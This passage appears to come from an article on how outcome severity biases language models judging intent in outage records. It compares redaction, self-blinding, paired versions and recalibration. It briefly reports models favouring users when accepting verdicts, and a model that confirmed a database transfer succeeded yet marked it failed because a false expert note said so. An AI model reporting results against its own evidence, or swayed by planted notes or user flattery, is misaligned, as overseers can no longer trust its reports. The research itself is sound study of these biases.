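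Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. At a temperature of zero, a model always gives its most likely answer. A model that called a minor outage intentional 30% of the time and a severe one 40% of the time would then answer "not intentional" to both, so the effect would disappear from the data.

Pairing the minor and severe versions of each story makes the test more efficient, because whatever makes the story suspicious in both versions cancels out when the researcher compares the model's two answers. The table uses Miller's formula to show how many stories it takes to detect the shift from 30% to 40%. The calculation assumes that a third of the variation is between stories and that a story's tendency to arouse suspicion has a correlation of 0.5 between its two versions.

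| Design | Answers per record | Stories needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different stories for minor and severe outages | 1 | 708 |
| Different stories for minor and severe outages | 10 | 284 |
| Both versions of every story | 1 | 295 |
| Both versions of every story | 10 | 83 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the last figure falls to 36. But the stories have to differ in substance, because 83 stories about booking systems that differ only in company name would be nearly the same story 83 times.

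### Judging before the outcome

If a model shows the effect, the supplier could ask it about the sender before telling it how long the outage lasted. Kneer and Skoczeń found that making estimates before learning the outcome helped people only a little, and it seems to have helped older models even less. Almeida and colleagues had their four models estimate the risk of harm, then told them the outcome and asked again. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 changed all six judgments according to the outcome, by 1.4 to 6 standard deviations, whereas the largest change among people was 0.83. Gemini Pro changed only its two estimates of probability, but it gave just 28 usable answers. The judgments were about risk, carelessness, blame and punishment, not intent.

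The early estimate is useful only if the supplier keeps it, for example by saving the model's first answer, ending the session and not asking again. This method ignores any evidence the length of the outage gives about the sender. To include that evidence, the supplier could multiply the saved odds by a likelihood ratio estimated from past outages, unless it knows that chance alone determined the length.

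### Hiding the outcome

Once a model has read about the damage, telling it to disregard the damage may not work. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with race and gender. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the applicant's race and gender. They measured how far each answer was from the model's answer when it didn't have that information. The table gives the average distance in log-odds, where a distance of 1 means the odds of a "yes" differ by a factor of about 2.7.

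| What the model received | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A request to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted version later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the average advantage of some groups, but they moved individual answers further from the blind ones. Self-blinding worked. In this method, the model sends a redacted description to a fresh copy of itself. When Christian and Mazor supplied the copy's answer, both models mostly adopted it and no longer significantly favoured any group.

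When told to ignore race and gender, the models consulted a copy of themselves in only 24% to 30% of cases, and they often left pronouns in the description that revealed the person's gender. In a separate test on disputes between a user and someone else, they were more likely to accept the copy's verdict when it favoured the user. A supplier would do better to redact the record with ordinary software and treat the copy's answer as final. The supplier would also have to remove indirect signs of severity, such as the number of complaints or the time of the repair.

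Neither model is current, and the study did not cover severity or intent. Warnings may also fail in other kinds of judgment. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores influenced models that grade other systems' work, and that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect in the one numerical case tested. Giving a model access to the logs may not prevent errors either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a model that checked a database transfer and confirmed all 200 rows had arrived, but still marked the transfer as failed because a false note from a supposed expert had called it faulty.

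Redaction can't hide the ending of a famous event from a model that learned it in training. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer from an earlier date. The models leaked less later knowledge when told to use only information from before that date than when told to assume it was today's date. Putting the instruction before the question also helped. Training models to criticise answers that used later knowledge worked better, reducing leaks by about 42 and 38 percentage points in two small models.

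Hiding the outcome makes a model's judgments less accurate when severity is evidence of intent. In the earlier example, a model without the severity couldn't distinguish the severe outages, about half of which were attacks, from the others. The supplier can limit this loss of accuracy by hiding how long the outage lasted but not why. If someone deliberately disabled the standby server, the supplier should include that in the model's input. Whoever decides on the response should still know how long the outage lasted.

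### Comparing both versions

When people saw both endings, many judged two equally careless actors alike. A supplier could similarly give a model the real record and a copy in which the outage lasted a minute, then ask whether the sender's intent differs. But the model may give matching answers only for consistency. Christian and Mazor's result with the redacted description also suggests that a model doesn't judge the same way after seeing both versions as it would after seeing only one.

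Running the two versions in separate sessions avoids this. If the estimates differ by more than repeated answers to the same record usually do, severity has affected this judgment, which an investigator can't establish about a human colleague. The supplier can then ask whether the sender had any control over how long the outage lasted. Unlike hiding the outcome, comparing the estimates doesn't discard evidence unless the supplier forces them to match.

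### Base rates and recalibration

Giving people an expert's estimate of the flood risk reduced the outcome's effect on their judgments. Nakayashiki's agents made fewer bad choices after a chance failure when the log included a note that failures were independent. That comparison was between different simulated workplaces, so it only suggests that the note helped.

For the supplier's problem, the model needs to know that 5% of outages are attacks and that about 1% of accidents and 20% of attacks are severe. Without the severity rates, it has to guess how much severity matters. Giving the model accurate figures discards no evidence, but official statistics on major incidents would be the wrong ones to use because they cover only severe cases. The model could also anchor on the stated 5%, as the grading models did on earlier scores, so the researcher should check that its estimate of the probability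 of an attack still rises sharply when the log contains a plan to attack.

The supplier can also correct the model's answers afterwards, using past outages whose cause it knows. Suppose the model gave a 70% chance of attack to each of 100 severe outages, and 40 turned out to be attacks. Its odds were 3.5 times too high, so the supplier divides them by 3.5 for future severe outages, and an estimate of 50% becomes 22%. The supplier makes a separate correction for minor and moderate outages. This method preserves what severity indicates, on average, about the cause, but it treats all severe outages alike, whether chance or the sender made them severe.

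*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) proposes a different correction, which adds random noise to a model's scores according to how sensitive they are to a measured bias. The noise limits the influence of the bias but also obscures real differences between cases.

Recalibration needs many resolved cases. To estimate the share of attacks among severe outages to within 10 percentage points, the supplier would need about 96 severe outages, which at the rates in the example means nearly 5,000 outages in total. Recalibration also depends on investigators having identified the causes correctly. If they tend to mistake severe accidents for attacks, recalibration will train the model to make the same mistake, and its agreement with the investigators will look like accuracy.
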